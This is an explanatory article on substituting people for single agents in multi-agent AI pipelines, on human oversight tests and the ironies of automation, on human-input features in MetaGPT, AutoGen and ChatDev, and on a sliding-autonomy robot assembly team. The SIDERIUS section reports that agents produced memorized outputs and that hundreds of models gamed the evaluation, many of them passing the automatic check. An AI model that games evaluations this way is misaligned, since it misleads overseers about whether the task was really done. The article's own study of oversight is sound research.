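# Substituting humans into individual roles within multi-agent AI pipelines

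## What it means to put a person in an agent's role

In a multi-agent pipeline, several AI agents each do one part of a job and pass their output on. Some pipelines allow substitution, in which a person does the work of one agent while the other agents carry on as before. Some builders of agent software present this as a way to give people more control over work that machines mostly do, but how much control it gives is hard to judge.

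*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots) together with software that runs the model in a loop, so that it can work through a problem in several steps, try different strategies and adapt to the results. In a pipeline, each agent also has a role, which defines the inputs it receives, the product it must deliver and the decisions it may make.

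*ProgRouter* (2026) formally describes a pipeline in which a coordinator agent splits up the task and sends the pieces to worker agents with roles such as analyst or coder. Each role *r* has a set *M_r* of models eligible to fill it, and substitution amounts to adding a person to that set. The rest of the pipeline can stay as it is, so the option is easy to offer. In the agent-building software MetaGPT, it takes one switch.

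### A pipeline with four roles

Suppose an online shop has a bug that charges customers' bank cards the full price even when they pay partly with a gift card. Four agents handle the repair.

| Role | Receives | Produces | May decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The bug report and the existing code | A repair plan, with the conditions a repair must meet | What the problem is and what would count as solving it |
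| Coder | The plan and the code | Changed code | How to carry out the plan |
| Tester | The changed code and the conditions | Test results | Which tests to run and whether they are enough |
| Reviewer | The plan, the changed code and the test results | An approval or a list of objections | Whether the change goes live or back to the coder |

A person could fill the role in any of the four rows. In *AgentForge*, Fang, Zhang and Huang (2026) describe a real system, very similar to this one, that they built to train novice programmers. The novice plays one of four roles and AI agents play the other three, though the review comes before the tests. When the work reaches the novice's role, the workflow pauses and the screen shows the bug report, the relevant files, a transcript of recent steps and a summary of what the previous role delivered. The novice then writes a prompt telling an AI system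 how to do the role's work. This is a weaker form of substitution than writing the code oneself, because the novice directs the work without doing all of it by hand. *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025) makes the degree of substitution explicit by letting each agent be set to automatic, partly human or fully human.

### Substitution, approval and supervision

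People use "human in the loop" to describe several different arrangements. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three traditions. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons they authorize consequential actions, and in machine learning their responses help to train the model. Writers on agents also disagree about its meaning. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) uses it for people who direct whole workflows instead of carrying out individual tasks, while DeepWisdom's *Human Engagement*, a tutorial for MetaGPT, uses it for a person who carries out a single task in an agent's place.

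A person can be involved in a multi-agent pipeline through substitution, approval, or supervision. In substitution, she fills a role that an agent would otherwise fill. For example, a programmer writes the gift-card repair herself. In approval, she accepts or rejects an agent's output, such as a repair written by the coder agent. In supervision, she watches the pipeline run from outside and can stop or change it.

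Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person inside a process from a person outside it. The person inside is a "gate," without whose contribution the process produces nothing, while the person outside is a "switch" who can redirect a process that runs by default. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with two neighboring steps on an older scale of automation. At one step, the computer acts on its suggestion if the human approves; at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the human is away, the computer does nothing at the first step but goes ahead at the second.

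In both substitution and approval, the pipeline waits for a person, but only a substitute has to do the role's work. The programmer has to understand the payment code to write the repair, but she can approve a repair without understanding the code. The distinction is less clear for the reviewer, whose work is judging. A person who takes that role and examines the plan, code and test results has substituted for the reviewer, while a person who glances at the screen and clicks has only approved. Baum and Laux make a similar point about oversight: someone who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without real judgment, is a necessary part of the process but isn't overseeing it.

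A supervisor does much of the work before or after the agents act. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of a supervisor's five functions: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene, and learn for next time. For the shop, the supervisor might forbid the agents to touch stored card numbers, watch the run, halt it if necessary and tighten the rules afterwards.

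One person may do several of these things, but doing one doesn't accomplish the others. The programmer who is busy writing the repair, for example, isn't watching the tester. Baum and Laux warn that someone whose action the process needs is an actor in it, which brings engagement and familiarity but may reduce the critical distance that oversight requires.

### Why designers offer the option

The most obvious reason to put a person in an agent's role is quality. DeepWisdom mentions quality assurance and guidance in critical decisions, along with role playing in games. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why policymakers put people into automated decisions, starting with the correction of errors. Its cautionary example is a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human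 involvement. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewed the case. Human review seems to have helped a great deal (assuming the two groups of cases were comparable), but it still let many false accusations through.

Substitution also provides a fallback. If the coder agent fails at the gift-card bug five times in a row, a person can write that one change and the other three agents can continue. Crootof and colleagues call this a resilience role and compare it to a pilot taking over from a failing autopilot. Under the *Flexible Multi-Agent* framework, the system calls a person when the expected benefit of their guidance outweighs the time it takes and the agent's estimated probability of success, *M*, is below a minimum acceptable level, *R*. Any such rule depends on the estimate, so the system won't call a person if it wrongly rates the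 coder agent as reliable on a task the agent can't do.

A company may also want a named person who answers for the release. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they can affect it, know enough about the situation, and have control over their own actions. By this standard, a reviewer who lacks any of these can be blamed for the release but isn't morally responsible for it. Crootof and colleagues also note that the human is sometimes there to take the blame.

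### The claim, and four tests of control

The case for substitution as a form of control goes roughly like this:

1. Every decision in the pipeline belongs to some role.
2. A person can take any role.
3. Therefore a person can make any decision in the pipeline.
4. Therefore people remain in control.

The first three steps are fairly solid, at least for one decision at a time, but the move from the third to the fourth is weaker. "Can" in the third step refers to what the software permits, whereas control depends on what a real person could do when something goes wrong. Four tests help check whether a person in a particular role would have that control.

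*Authority* is the person's power to affect the outcome. Suppose the programmer takes the reviewer's role and rejects the repair, but the pipeline releases any change after three rejections. She has no authority because she can't prevent the release. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work.

*Notice* is whether the person learns in time that they need to act. Suppose the coder agent fixes the gift-card bug but introduces a rounding error in refunds. No test covers refund rounding, so all the tests pass. This is a silent defect, an error that the available automatic checks do not reveal. The programmer has full authority to take over the coder's role but no reason to think of doing so. Timing also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after doing something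 irreversible gives the person notification but no control.

*Capacity* means having the time, information and skill to act well. The programmer may know that the repair needs careful checking but have only ten minutes to review four thousand changed lines in a language she hardly uses. Sterz and colleagues note that an extreme lack of time also removes authority, since nobody can press a button that is available for only a split second.

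*Effect* is whether the person in the role decides something that matters to the outcome. Suppose the programmer takes the tester's role, but the planner left partial gift-card payments out of the conditions. She runs every test the conditions require and reports the results honestly, but the shop still overcharges people because the planner made the important decision.

A designer can improve one test at the expense of another. Giving a person more information helps with notice in principle, but in practice it overwhelms their capacity to review it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a person who approves only the high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level detail, but a person who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

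These tests overlap with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Their "causal power" covers authority and effect. Their "epistemic access," meaning enough knowledge of the situation, covers notice and part of capacity, and their "self-control" includes being able to keep one's attention on the job. Their last condition, "fitting intentions," has no counterpart here, because none of the four tests checks whether the person wants to do the job properly. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of repairs released could pass all four and still approve every repair without properly checking it.

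### Bainbridge's argument

Capacity is the test a designer can most easily overlook, because the person may have had plenty of it when the system was new. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants and, to some extent, aircraft, explains why capacity tends not to last.

Her argument starts with the designer, who may think human operators are unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator is supposed to watch the automatic system and, if it fails, call someone more experienced or take over.

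But taking over requires skills, and skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with very few actions, but after a long time just monitoring, they may overshoot and have to keep correcting, as an inexperienced operator does. Knowledge also depends on use. People recall efficiently what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Moreover, the operator is likely to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The shop could face the same problem. A programmer who has worked on payment code for ten years can take the coder's role today, but her successor, who has only ever approved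 agents' changes, may not be able to.

Even a well-practiced operator needs to know what is going on. According to Bainbridge, operators keep in mind predictions and decisions about the process, more than raw readings, and these take time to build up. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Researchers now use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. It matters most at a handoff, when a task passes from machine to person or back while the system is running. Takeover time is the time from when a person is asked or needs to act until they have taken control. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has to take over quickly can act only on minimal information.

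A handoff can also go wrong because people don't know it has happened. Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the US destroyer *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The ship's navigation system let steering pass between stations without the helmsmen realizing, and it displayed which station had control in very small type.

Bainbridge thought that even monitoring an automated system is hard for a human operator. People cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it, and then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer also decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can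 only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task," since it is unclear how far to trust the operator's judgment if the company automated those decisions because human judgment wasn't good enough.

Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Some of this clearly doesn't carry over to AI pipelines. The gift-card repair requires no delicate handling of valves, and a pipeline, unlike an aircraft, can often stop and wait. This is an advantage, since Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. But pausing doesn't restore skills lost through lack of practice, and someone still has to notice that a pause is needed. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three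 technology-dependent fields, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the ironies also apply to AI agents, and add that in a pipeline of planners, executors and evaluators, the interaction between roles can obscure critical information before any person sees the output. Laboratory experiments on monitoring and taking over have tested parts of the argument directly.

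Bainbridge's argument also gives some support to substitution. One of her remedies was to have operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that seemed absurd, practice on a simulator. The pipeline equivalent of working by hand is to substitute a person for an agent routinely. A programmer who writes every tenth repair herself keeps up her skills and her knowledge of the payment code. If she can write repairs but hasn't done so since spring, she is in much the same position as the operator in the control room.

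## MetaGPT's switch for playing an agent's role

MetaGPT is an open-source framework for building teams of AI agents. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent systems hosted at MIT, these agents hold jobs like those in a software company, such as engineer or tester, and communicate through a shared pool of messages. To give one of these jobs to a person, the programmer adds `is_human=True` to the line of code that creates the role.

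### Playing the reviewer

DeepWisdom demonstrates the setting on a team of three. A coder writes a short program, a tester writes unit tests for it (automatic checks of small pieces of a program), and a reviewer comments on the tests. Language models normally fill all three roles. If a person plays the reviewer, the run goes like this:

1. The coder agent writes the program.
2. The tester agent writes tests for it.
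3. The run pauses until the person types a comment, such as a request to test an unusual input.
4. The comment goes to the tester agent, which writes a new version of the tests.

The run pauses each time the reviewer's turn comes. The coder and tester agents don't change. The same switch works on other roles, because it doesn't depend on what the role does or on the team's procedure.

The switch is this general because the person replaces only the language model inside the role. MetaGPT reaches different companies' models through separate code files, known as providers. A copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, has a file for human input in the same folder as the files for OpenAI's models and Amazon's model service. The role keeps the same instructions, place in the order of turns and message destination whether a model or a person supplies the text.

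The other agents receive the person's text as if an agent had written it. In the sample code in Tencent Cloud's *AI智能体(四)*, a Chinese tutorial on MetaGPT, each outgoing message has a label for the role that sent it but not for who was playing that role, so the tester agent has no particular reason to weigh a person's objection more heavily than an agent's. If the programmer from the online shop plays the reviewer and remembers that gift-card refunds went wrong two years ago, her warning reaches the tester in the same form as an agent's review.

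### What the person may type

According to DeepWisdom, the person has to type into a terminal, which is awkward for anything longer than a line. She must also write in the format that the role's prompt specifies for a model, because the code that handles the reply is written for that format. In the Tencent Cloud tutorial, for example, the coder's prompt requires a Python function with two runnable test cases, inside code markers and with no other text. A person who follows this prompt can't add a note that she is unsure about, say, the rounding.

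When developers write their own code for how a role behaves, the person can also stand in only for actions that the developer registered with the role beforehand, and can't add new ones.

DeepWisdom promised to fix the awkward input and strict format in a later update, but the tutorial still lists both problems. DEV.co, which catalogues open-source software, dates MetaGPT's latest release to April 2024, although the code changed as recently as January 2026.

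### AutoGen and ChatDev

Other frameworks ask for human input at different points. In older versions of Microsoft's AutoGen, each agent's setting for human input could be NEVER, ALWAYS or TERMINATE. With the default, TERMINATE, the agent asked for input only when the conversation was about to end. The person could read an incoming message and either answer it or let the agent answer. AG2 is a project that continues the older AutoGen. According to its *Human in the Loop* documentation, an agent set to ALWAYS uses the person's text as its own response, so the person fully substitutes for the agent.

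Newer versions of AutoGen add a person to the team instead of putting her in an agent's place. Microsoft's *Human in the Loop* describes an agent that represents the user and passes on what she types. In some teams this agent gets a regular turn, while in others a model or a rule picks who goes next, so she may have to wait to be picked. The whole team stops while she replies, in a state that the software can't save or resume. Microsoft therefore recommends the method only for short interactions, such as clicking an approval button. For longer ones, it suggests letting the run end, saving the team's state and giving the feedback at the start of the next run.

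That advice suits approval much better than substitution. Writing the gift-card repair by hand might take an afternoon, and a crash in that time could lose the run. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* reported that Microsoft has since stopped adding features to AutoGen. Microsoft (2026) describes workflows in AutoGen's successor, Agent Framework, that combine human input with checkpointing, which saves progress along the way and should make long pauses safer.

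ChatDev, another team of software-writing agents, gained a human mode in September 2023, but a person could play only the reviewer, who made suggestions to the programmer agent. In ChatDev 2.0, a designer can put a human step anywhere in the workflow. According to the documentation page *Human Node*, the workflow pauses at that step, a web page shows the person what has happened so far, and their reply goes on to the next step. They can also attach files, which is an improvement on a terminal.

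The effect of a reviewer's reply depends on the routes the designer has drawn. In one example in *Human Node*, an article goes back to the writer agent unless the reviewer types ACCEPT. Another example tells the reviewer to type either APPROVED or suggestions for changes, but the only route out of that step is for replies containing APPROVED, so nobody receives the suggestions even though the reviewer followed the instructions. *Human Node* also recommends considering a timeout so that a workflow doesn't wait forever. If the work goes ahead when the time runs out, a reviewer who hasn't replied has no control over it.

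### One contract for people and agents

In MetaGPT, the person has to imitate a model's output. A cleaner approach is to specify the output itself and accept it from anyone. *Beyond a Better Score* (Ma, Venetoulias and colleagues, October 2026) presents SIDERIUS, a system that takes this approach. Its agents develop machine-learning models for physics data, with separate agents for jobs such as analyzing the data, proposing a model and writing the model's code.

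Each agent has a contract that lists the inputs it needs, the output it must deliver and what each part of the output means. The contract is typed, meaning that every field takes a particular kind of content, so software can check whether an output fits. For example, the proposing agent's output contains a description of a model, its mathematical definition and a starting configuration. The system copies these fields into the coding agent's input and adds the task and some information about the workspace. The coding agent doesn't need the proposer's reasoning, so a physicist can write the proposal instead and the coding agent can work from it as usual.

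Ma and colleagues let a scientist give approval, advise an agent, or run a single agent without the rest of the workflow. But a proposal needs more than free prose, so some interface still has to turn what the scientist writes into the required fields and check them.

Their experiments compared six agent configurations: the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and four versions of SIDERIUS. Human advice was off in all six, and they excluded earlier runs that had used it. They present the human interfaces as something the architecture supports, but they did not test them with people or measure whether a physicist in the proposer's role improves the results.

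The experiments do show that a well-formed output can be far from correct. The task was to recover a known signal from the noisy readings of a dark matter detector. Some of the agents' models ignored the readings and produced a memorized wave instead. The highest score was 14.7, although perfect recovery would score only 10.1. During the runs, an automatic check screened for obvious failures, such as output that was almost all one value. A later review by an AI judge, which physicists then checked, found that 733 models had gamed the evaluation, and 616 of these had passed the automatic check. A human substitute's work could contain silent defects like these, since a proposal can fit the contract and still be scientifically wrong.

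### The case for interchangeable roles

Even so, interchangeable roles have advantages. Agents in a pipeline already work from written inputs and produce written outputs, so either a person or an agent can write an output, as long as it contains everything the next role needs. The shop could have a programmer plan the repair on Monday and write the tests on Tuesday without rebuilding the pipeline.

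Clear interfaces also make the work easier to inspect. Every handoff leaves a document, and a manager can give the same plan to the programmer and the coder agent and compare their repairs. Clear interfaces also make it easier to give people the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended. Roles can be interchangeable outside software too. In one robot assembly team, the operator could take over any single robot.

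### The substitution myth

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long objected to a similar idea. A 1951 report on air traffic control included a list, associated with the psychologist Paul Fitts, of what people and machines each do better. Designers used such lists to divide tasks between them. As machines improved, researchers looked for ways to move tasks back and forth during the work.

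Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods used the name "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that lists of who does what can't solve the coordination problem, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, compare automated assistance to a five-year-old helping with the dishes, which leaves the adult with fewer plates to wash but a child to watch.

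These writers wrote mostly about machines that replace people, but the objection also applies when a person replaces an agent. Suppose the shop's tester agent writes two hundred tests in a minute, and the reviewer agent comments on all of them a few seconds later. When the programmer takes over the review, she can read perhaps twenty tests before lunch. Somebody now has to make the tester write fewer tests, put the important ones first and explain what each is for, or the programmer will have to skim. Replacing the reviewer has changed the tester's job, although nobody changed the tester's role in the software.

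Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested a related claim. They favor coactive design, in which designers start from what team members need from one another instead of what each can do alone. In their experiment, 24 students each played a simulated game with a software agent. The two players fetched colored blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. They couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent never made a mistake, but it reported only that it had finished a task.

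Each student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the student ordered every small move, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second level combined some of these moves into single commands. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a block of a given color. At the fourth, the agent needed only one command and chose which block to fetch.

The step from the third level to the fourth thus moved one kind of decision from the student to the agent. Students found the fourth level the least demanding, but they also had the least idea of what the agent was doing or would do next. The two players wasted more time carrying blocks of the same color, and the agent blocked the student's way into rooms far more often. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them at this level. When asked which team performed best, 63% of the students chose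 the third level and 17% the fourth.

The evidence has limits. Average completion times stopped improving at the highest level, but the differences between levels weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). The game was simple, and Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out any way for the players to coordinate. They also varied how much the agent did but never replaced a person with an agent. Still, the agent did its own tasks perfectly, so the students' work became harder to coordinate because their partner's role changed, not because the agent made mistakes.

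SIDERIUS is a more recent example that involves no people. Ma and colleagues ran it with and without its data analysis agent, under the same kind of contract. Adding the agent raised the share of valid models from 36% to 48% when the system followed a fixed sequence of steps, but lowered it from 64% to 2% when a language model chose which agent to call next. Ma and colleagues suspect that the extra information helped the model find more ways to game the evaluation, but they haven't tested this, and with only one run per configuration, some of the difference could be chance. If the effect is real, a role with an unchanged contract can help one pipeline and badly harm another.

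### How defenders can reply

A defender of interchangeable roles can point out that these problems often come from unwritten coordination. Colleagues in a control room learn a lot by watching one another, and replacing one of them disrupts this, but agents in a pipeline rely mostly on messages. If the next role needs to know the reasons for a decision, the contract can require them. SIDERIUS already has its data-analysis agent report the method, evidence, confidence and limitations behind each finding. The experimenters made the agent in the block game uninformative, and a rule that it must announce its next block would probably have prevented much of the duplicated work.

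The two sides are fairly close on this point. Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to build support for teamwork into a system from the beginning, not add it later as an interface layer. Designers could provide some of that support by writing a contract with both people and agents in mind. MetaGPT's switch is closer to what Bradshaw and colleagues criticize, since it puts a person into a role whose prompts and formats suit a model.

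The reply works best for information that designers can foresee. It does little about pace, because a contract can require reasons but can't make a person read two hundred tests in a few seconds. A contract for an output also doesn't settle who is qualified to produce it. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, argue that human involvement "is not interchangeable" because it depends on a person's responsibilities and expertise. A payment may need a particular manager's approval, and a legal question may need a compliance officer. They propose a separate component, shared by all of a company's agents, that finds the right person when a decision comes up. MetaGPT's setting has only two values, so whoever is at the keyboard becomes the reviewer.

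### The switch under the four tests

The switch does best on authority, but only within the role. In DeepWisdom's example, the person plays the reviewer, and her comments reach the tester agent and lead to new tests. If she notices that the program itself is wrong, she can ask for a test that exposes the mistake, but she can't send the program back for correction because the example has no route from the reviewer to the coder. She would have to stop the run or start again in the coder's role.

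The switch gives the person playing the role little warning that something is wrong. The pause lets her know when it is her turn, but it comes on every turn, whether or not there is a problem. The programmer also turns on the setting when creating the role, before the run has produced any work, and so has to guess where a person will be needed. If the programmer chooses the reviewer's role and the coder agent introduces a silent defect, the switch does not draw the human reviewer's attention to the code. AutoGen's older design is somewhat better here because a person can decide message by message whether to answer in the agent's place, but she must still recognize which message matters.

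The pause helps with capacity because the run waits as long as she needs to read the code, look things up or ask a colleague. The terminal and the strict format reduce that advantage somewhat, and the switch can't give her the skill to judge payment code. How well people review agents' code, even with enough time, is a separate question.

A person's effect depends almost entirely on which role she takes. As the reviewer in the example, she influences the tests, but by then the coder has already decided how the program works. The same setting, `is_human=True`, would let a person take the planner's role in the gift-card pipeline and set the conditions that every later role works from.

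## A robot assembly team whose operator could take over any robot

With MetaGPT's switch, the programmer decides before a run which role a person will play. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a team of three robots that a remote operator could join mid-task, taking over whichever robot needed help and then leaving again. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes the team and two experiments. The researchers call the approach sliding autonomy because control of a task can slide between a person and the software during the work.

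NASA paid for the research. The long-term aim was to build huge structures in space, such as solar power arrays a kilometer wide, with many robot teams and a few operators on Earth. Those operators wouldn't be able to watch every robot, so the software would have to decide when to call them.

### Three robots and a square frame

In the laboratory, the robots built a square frame from four beams and four connectors, called nodes. The nodes stood on casters as a rough imitation of conditions in space. A node would roll away when a beam was pushed into it unless another robot held it still. Each robot had one role:

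- The Roving Eye, a wheeled robot with a pair of cameras, located the parts by the bar codes on them. The other two robots had no cameras and relied on its data.
- The Crane lowered a hollow square onto a node to hold it in place.
- The Mobile Manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, held each beam with an electromagnet and pushed its ends into the nodes.

To build one side, the Crane braced a node and the Mobile Manipulator inserted one end of a beam. The Crane and the Roving Eye then moved to the other end, and the robots repeated the process. Without the operator's help, the robots took 7.3 minutes per side on average and succeeded 75% of the time. If each side succeeds or fails independently, they have a 32% chance of finishing a whole square.

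Each robot could do only its own job, but the operator could do all three. None of the robots planned the work. The designers wrote a fixed order of tasks into the software, intending to add a planning layer later.

### Acting and monitoring

Sellner and colleagues split nearly every task into an acting part, which moves the robot, and a monitoring part, which detects failures and determines when the task is finished. Either the software or the operator can do each part, so a person can take over one and leave the other to the software.

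When the Mobile Manipulator pushes a beam into a node, for example, the software is good at the movement but sometimes can't tell whether the beam is fully in, because the final gap is about as small as the Roving Eye's measurement error. The operator can look for other clues in the video, so she may do the monitoring while the robot acts.

The reverse arrangement is better when the Roving Eye has lost a bar code and has to search for it. The software can only scan the area in a grid, whereas the operator understands the layout and can guess where to point the camera. She can't easily tell when the software has recognized the code, so she steers the camera and the software reports when it has found the code.

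This is a finer division than MetaGPT offers. In the gift-card pipeline, the equivalent would be the programmer writing the repair while the coder agent checks whether it is complete, or vice versa.

### Who can start a takeover

The researchers compared four modes of working.

| Mode | Who does the work | Who can start a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The software | Nobody |
| Help on request | The software, except for tasks it gives to the operator | The software |
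| Shared initiative | The software, except for tasks the operator has been given or has taken | The software or the operator |
| Remote control | The operator | Nobody needs to, since she controls all the robots throughout |

Help on request suits an operator who has other work to do. It also gives her much less authority, because she can't interrupt the robots even if she sees one about to make a mistake. Under shared initiative she can take over any task at any time, but this helps only if she is paying attention.

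### When the software should ask for help

The software decides who will make the next attempt when a task starts and again after each failure. A simple rule would be to let the robot try twice and then call a person. Sellner and colleagues wanted the choice to depend on how well this robot and this operator usually do the task, an approach that Sellner, Simmons and Singh (2005), in *User Modelling for Principled Sliding Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, had already outlined. The software therefore estimates how long the task will take if the robot goes next and how long it will take if the operator does, and it picks the shorter time. For the robot, the estimate is

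expected time = *P* × *S* + (1 − *P*) × (*F* + *N*)

where *P* is the probability that the attempt succeeds, *S* is the time a successful attempt takes, *F* is the time a failed attempt takes, and *N* is the expected time of what follows a failure. The software works out *N* by making the same comparison again, this time for a robot that has failed once more, so the calculation looks several attempts ahead. It stops where the records run out, because the software assumes that an attempt after more failures than it has ever recorded will succeed.

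In an invented example, a successful attempt takes the robot 60 seconds, a failed one takes 90, and the operator always succeeds in 120. A robot that has failed once in this example will probably fail again, so the operator makes any second attempt and *N* is 120.

- If *P* = 0.75, the robot's expected time is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (90 + 120) = 97.5 seconds. This beats the operator's 120 seconds, so the robot goes first.
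- If *P* = 0.5, the robot's expected time is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (90 + 120) = 135 seconds, so the software calls the operator immediately.

The two are equal at *P* = 0.6. This threshold also depends on the operator. If she needs 30 seconds to understand the situation before she starts, her total rises to 150 seconds and the threshold falls to 0.5. A novice who takes 360 seconds would make the first attempt only if the robot's chance of success were below about 23%.

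The rule therefore gives the most work to people who are already fast. Sellner and colleagues noticed that a strong operator might be called back almost as soon as she returned to her other work, while a weak one might get only a few calls in fifteen minutes. This makes sense if the goal is to finish the frame quickly, but it gives weaker operators little of the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended.

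The software keeps separate records for each operator and updates them during the work. It also groups attempts by the number of failures before them, since one failure makes another more likely. For a beginner, it fits a learning curve to her past times to predict how long her next attempt will take. After 15 to 20 attempts, when her times have usually leveled off, it uses averages instead.

Sellner and colleagues admit that the method has several weaknesses. An operator can't easily give a task back, because the software repeats its calculation, reaches the same answer and returns the task to her. The software also times the operator only from when the task switches to her, so if the robot gives up near the end, the records make her look faster than she is.

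The software also does not account for whether the operator is busy. It may request her help with several tasks at once, leaving robots waiting. Waiting is fairly harmless while the Crane is holding a node still, but not every robot can stop safely wherever it is. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) therefore includes a requirement that a robot remain in a safe state if the transfer of control to a person fails.

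A newer rule takes some account of workload. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, developed it for a nursing robot with one operator in the room and another at a distance. For each failure, the rule scores both operators on their abilities and past speed, then subtracts a penalty for the share of total repair time each has already spent. In simulations, the pair resolved 95% of failures within the time limit, compared with 78% when the software chose an operator at random. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and because the penalty is based on past work, the rule could still assign a failure to an operator who is busy but has done little so far.

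Neither rule accounts for serious harm. The Carnegie Mellon rule measures a failure only by the time lost, although some failures in the experiments ended the attempt for good. Sellner and colleagues considered adding the cost of repairs and labor. A software company would need something similar, because an agent that writes a refund rule quickly may still be the wrong choice if one mistake would cost thousands of customers money.

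### The first experiment

The first experiment compared the four modes over 120 trials, each an attempt to build one side of the square. The robots did 24 trials alone. Two operators each did 12 by remote control, 16 with help on request and 20 with shared initiative, in random order.

Both operators were members of the project. The researchers had hoped to use outsiders, but after 14 hours of training, novices still took three times as long as experts. By the capacity test, the novices weren't close to being adequate substitutes, despite their training and full authority over the robots.

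During remote control, the operator faced away from the robots and worked from one camera's video and a computer drawing of the parts. During help on request, her screen was off and she did an unrelated task until a sound alerted her. During shared initiative, she watched the robots constantly and had instructions to take over whenever she could do something faster.

Excluding failed trials, remote control took 729 to 911 seconds on average, depending on the operator, while the modes with any autonomy took 437 to 492. Success generally rose with the amount of human involvement, from 75% under full autonomy to an average of 96% under remote control. If success on each of the square's four sides were independent, the chance of completing the square would be about 85% under remote control and 32% under full autonomy.

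The two mixed modes were about as fast as the robots alone and usually more reliable, though less reliable than remote control. The exception was one operator whose success rate with help on request was no better than that of the robots alone. Sellner and colleagues explain that this mode can improve reliability only if the software recognizes the failures that need help. This operator was also slightly slower under shared initiative than with help on request, perhaps because she stepped in when the robots would have been faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

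On a standard workload questionnaire, remote control scored about twice as high as the mixed modes. The two operators disagreed about help on request. One reported a low workload, but the other was frustrated, probably by the interruptions. *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly* (Simmons, Singh and colleagues, 2007), a later overview of the project, says that operators who didn't have to monitor constantly had a much lower workload. The 2006 results support this for only one of the two operators.

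The experiment used only two operators, both experts, and few trials, so it can't show how large the benefit would be for other people. Success rates of 75% and 96% in 24 trials each mean roughly six failures and one failure. Heger and Singh (2006) reached a similar conclusion in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* with the help of a mathematical model, but they belonged to the same project, so this isn't independent confirmation.

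### Catching up from a replay

An operator who has been doing something else needs to regain situation awareness before she can help. The software kept a recording of the last few seconds so that she could see what had led to the request. The second experiment tested how long the recording should be and what it should show.

The 32 participants read about the task and saw one example of each of seven kinds of docking failure. They then watched recordings of failed dockings and picked the reason the robot had asked for help from a list. Between trials they played a video game, to simulate an operator having other work to do.

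The four displays were the Roving Eye's video alone, that video with a technical drawing of the beam and node, that video with two other camera views, and all of these together. Each display could be a still image or a recording of 5, 10 or 20 seconds, which made 16 combinations. Each participant completed six trials with each of four combinations.

Participants answered fastest when they had 5 to 10 seconds of the Roving Eye's video and the drawing. Response times included watching the whole recording, which participants had to do before answering. Even so, they took longer with a still image than with a short recording, presumably because they had to work out what had been happening. They also took longer with a 20-second recording than with a short one.

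Accuracy followed a different pattern and was highest with 20 seconds of recording and the additional camera views. Once people had those views, the drawing made no significant difference to accuracy. *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that accuracy was highest with 10 seconds. The conflict is small, since the later analysis found no significant difference between 10 and 20 seconds.

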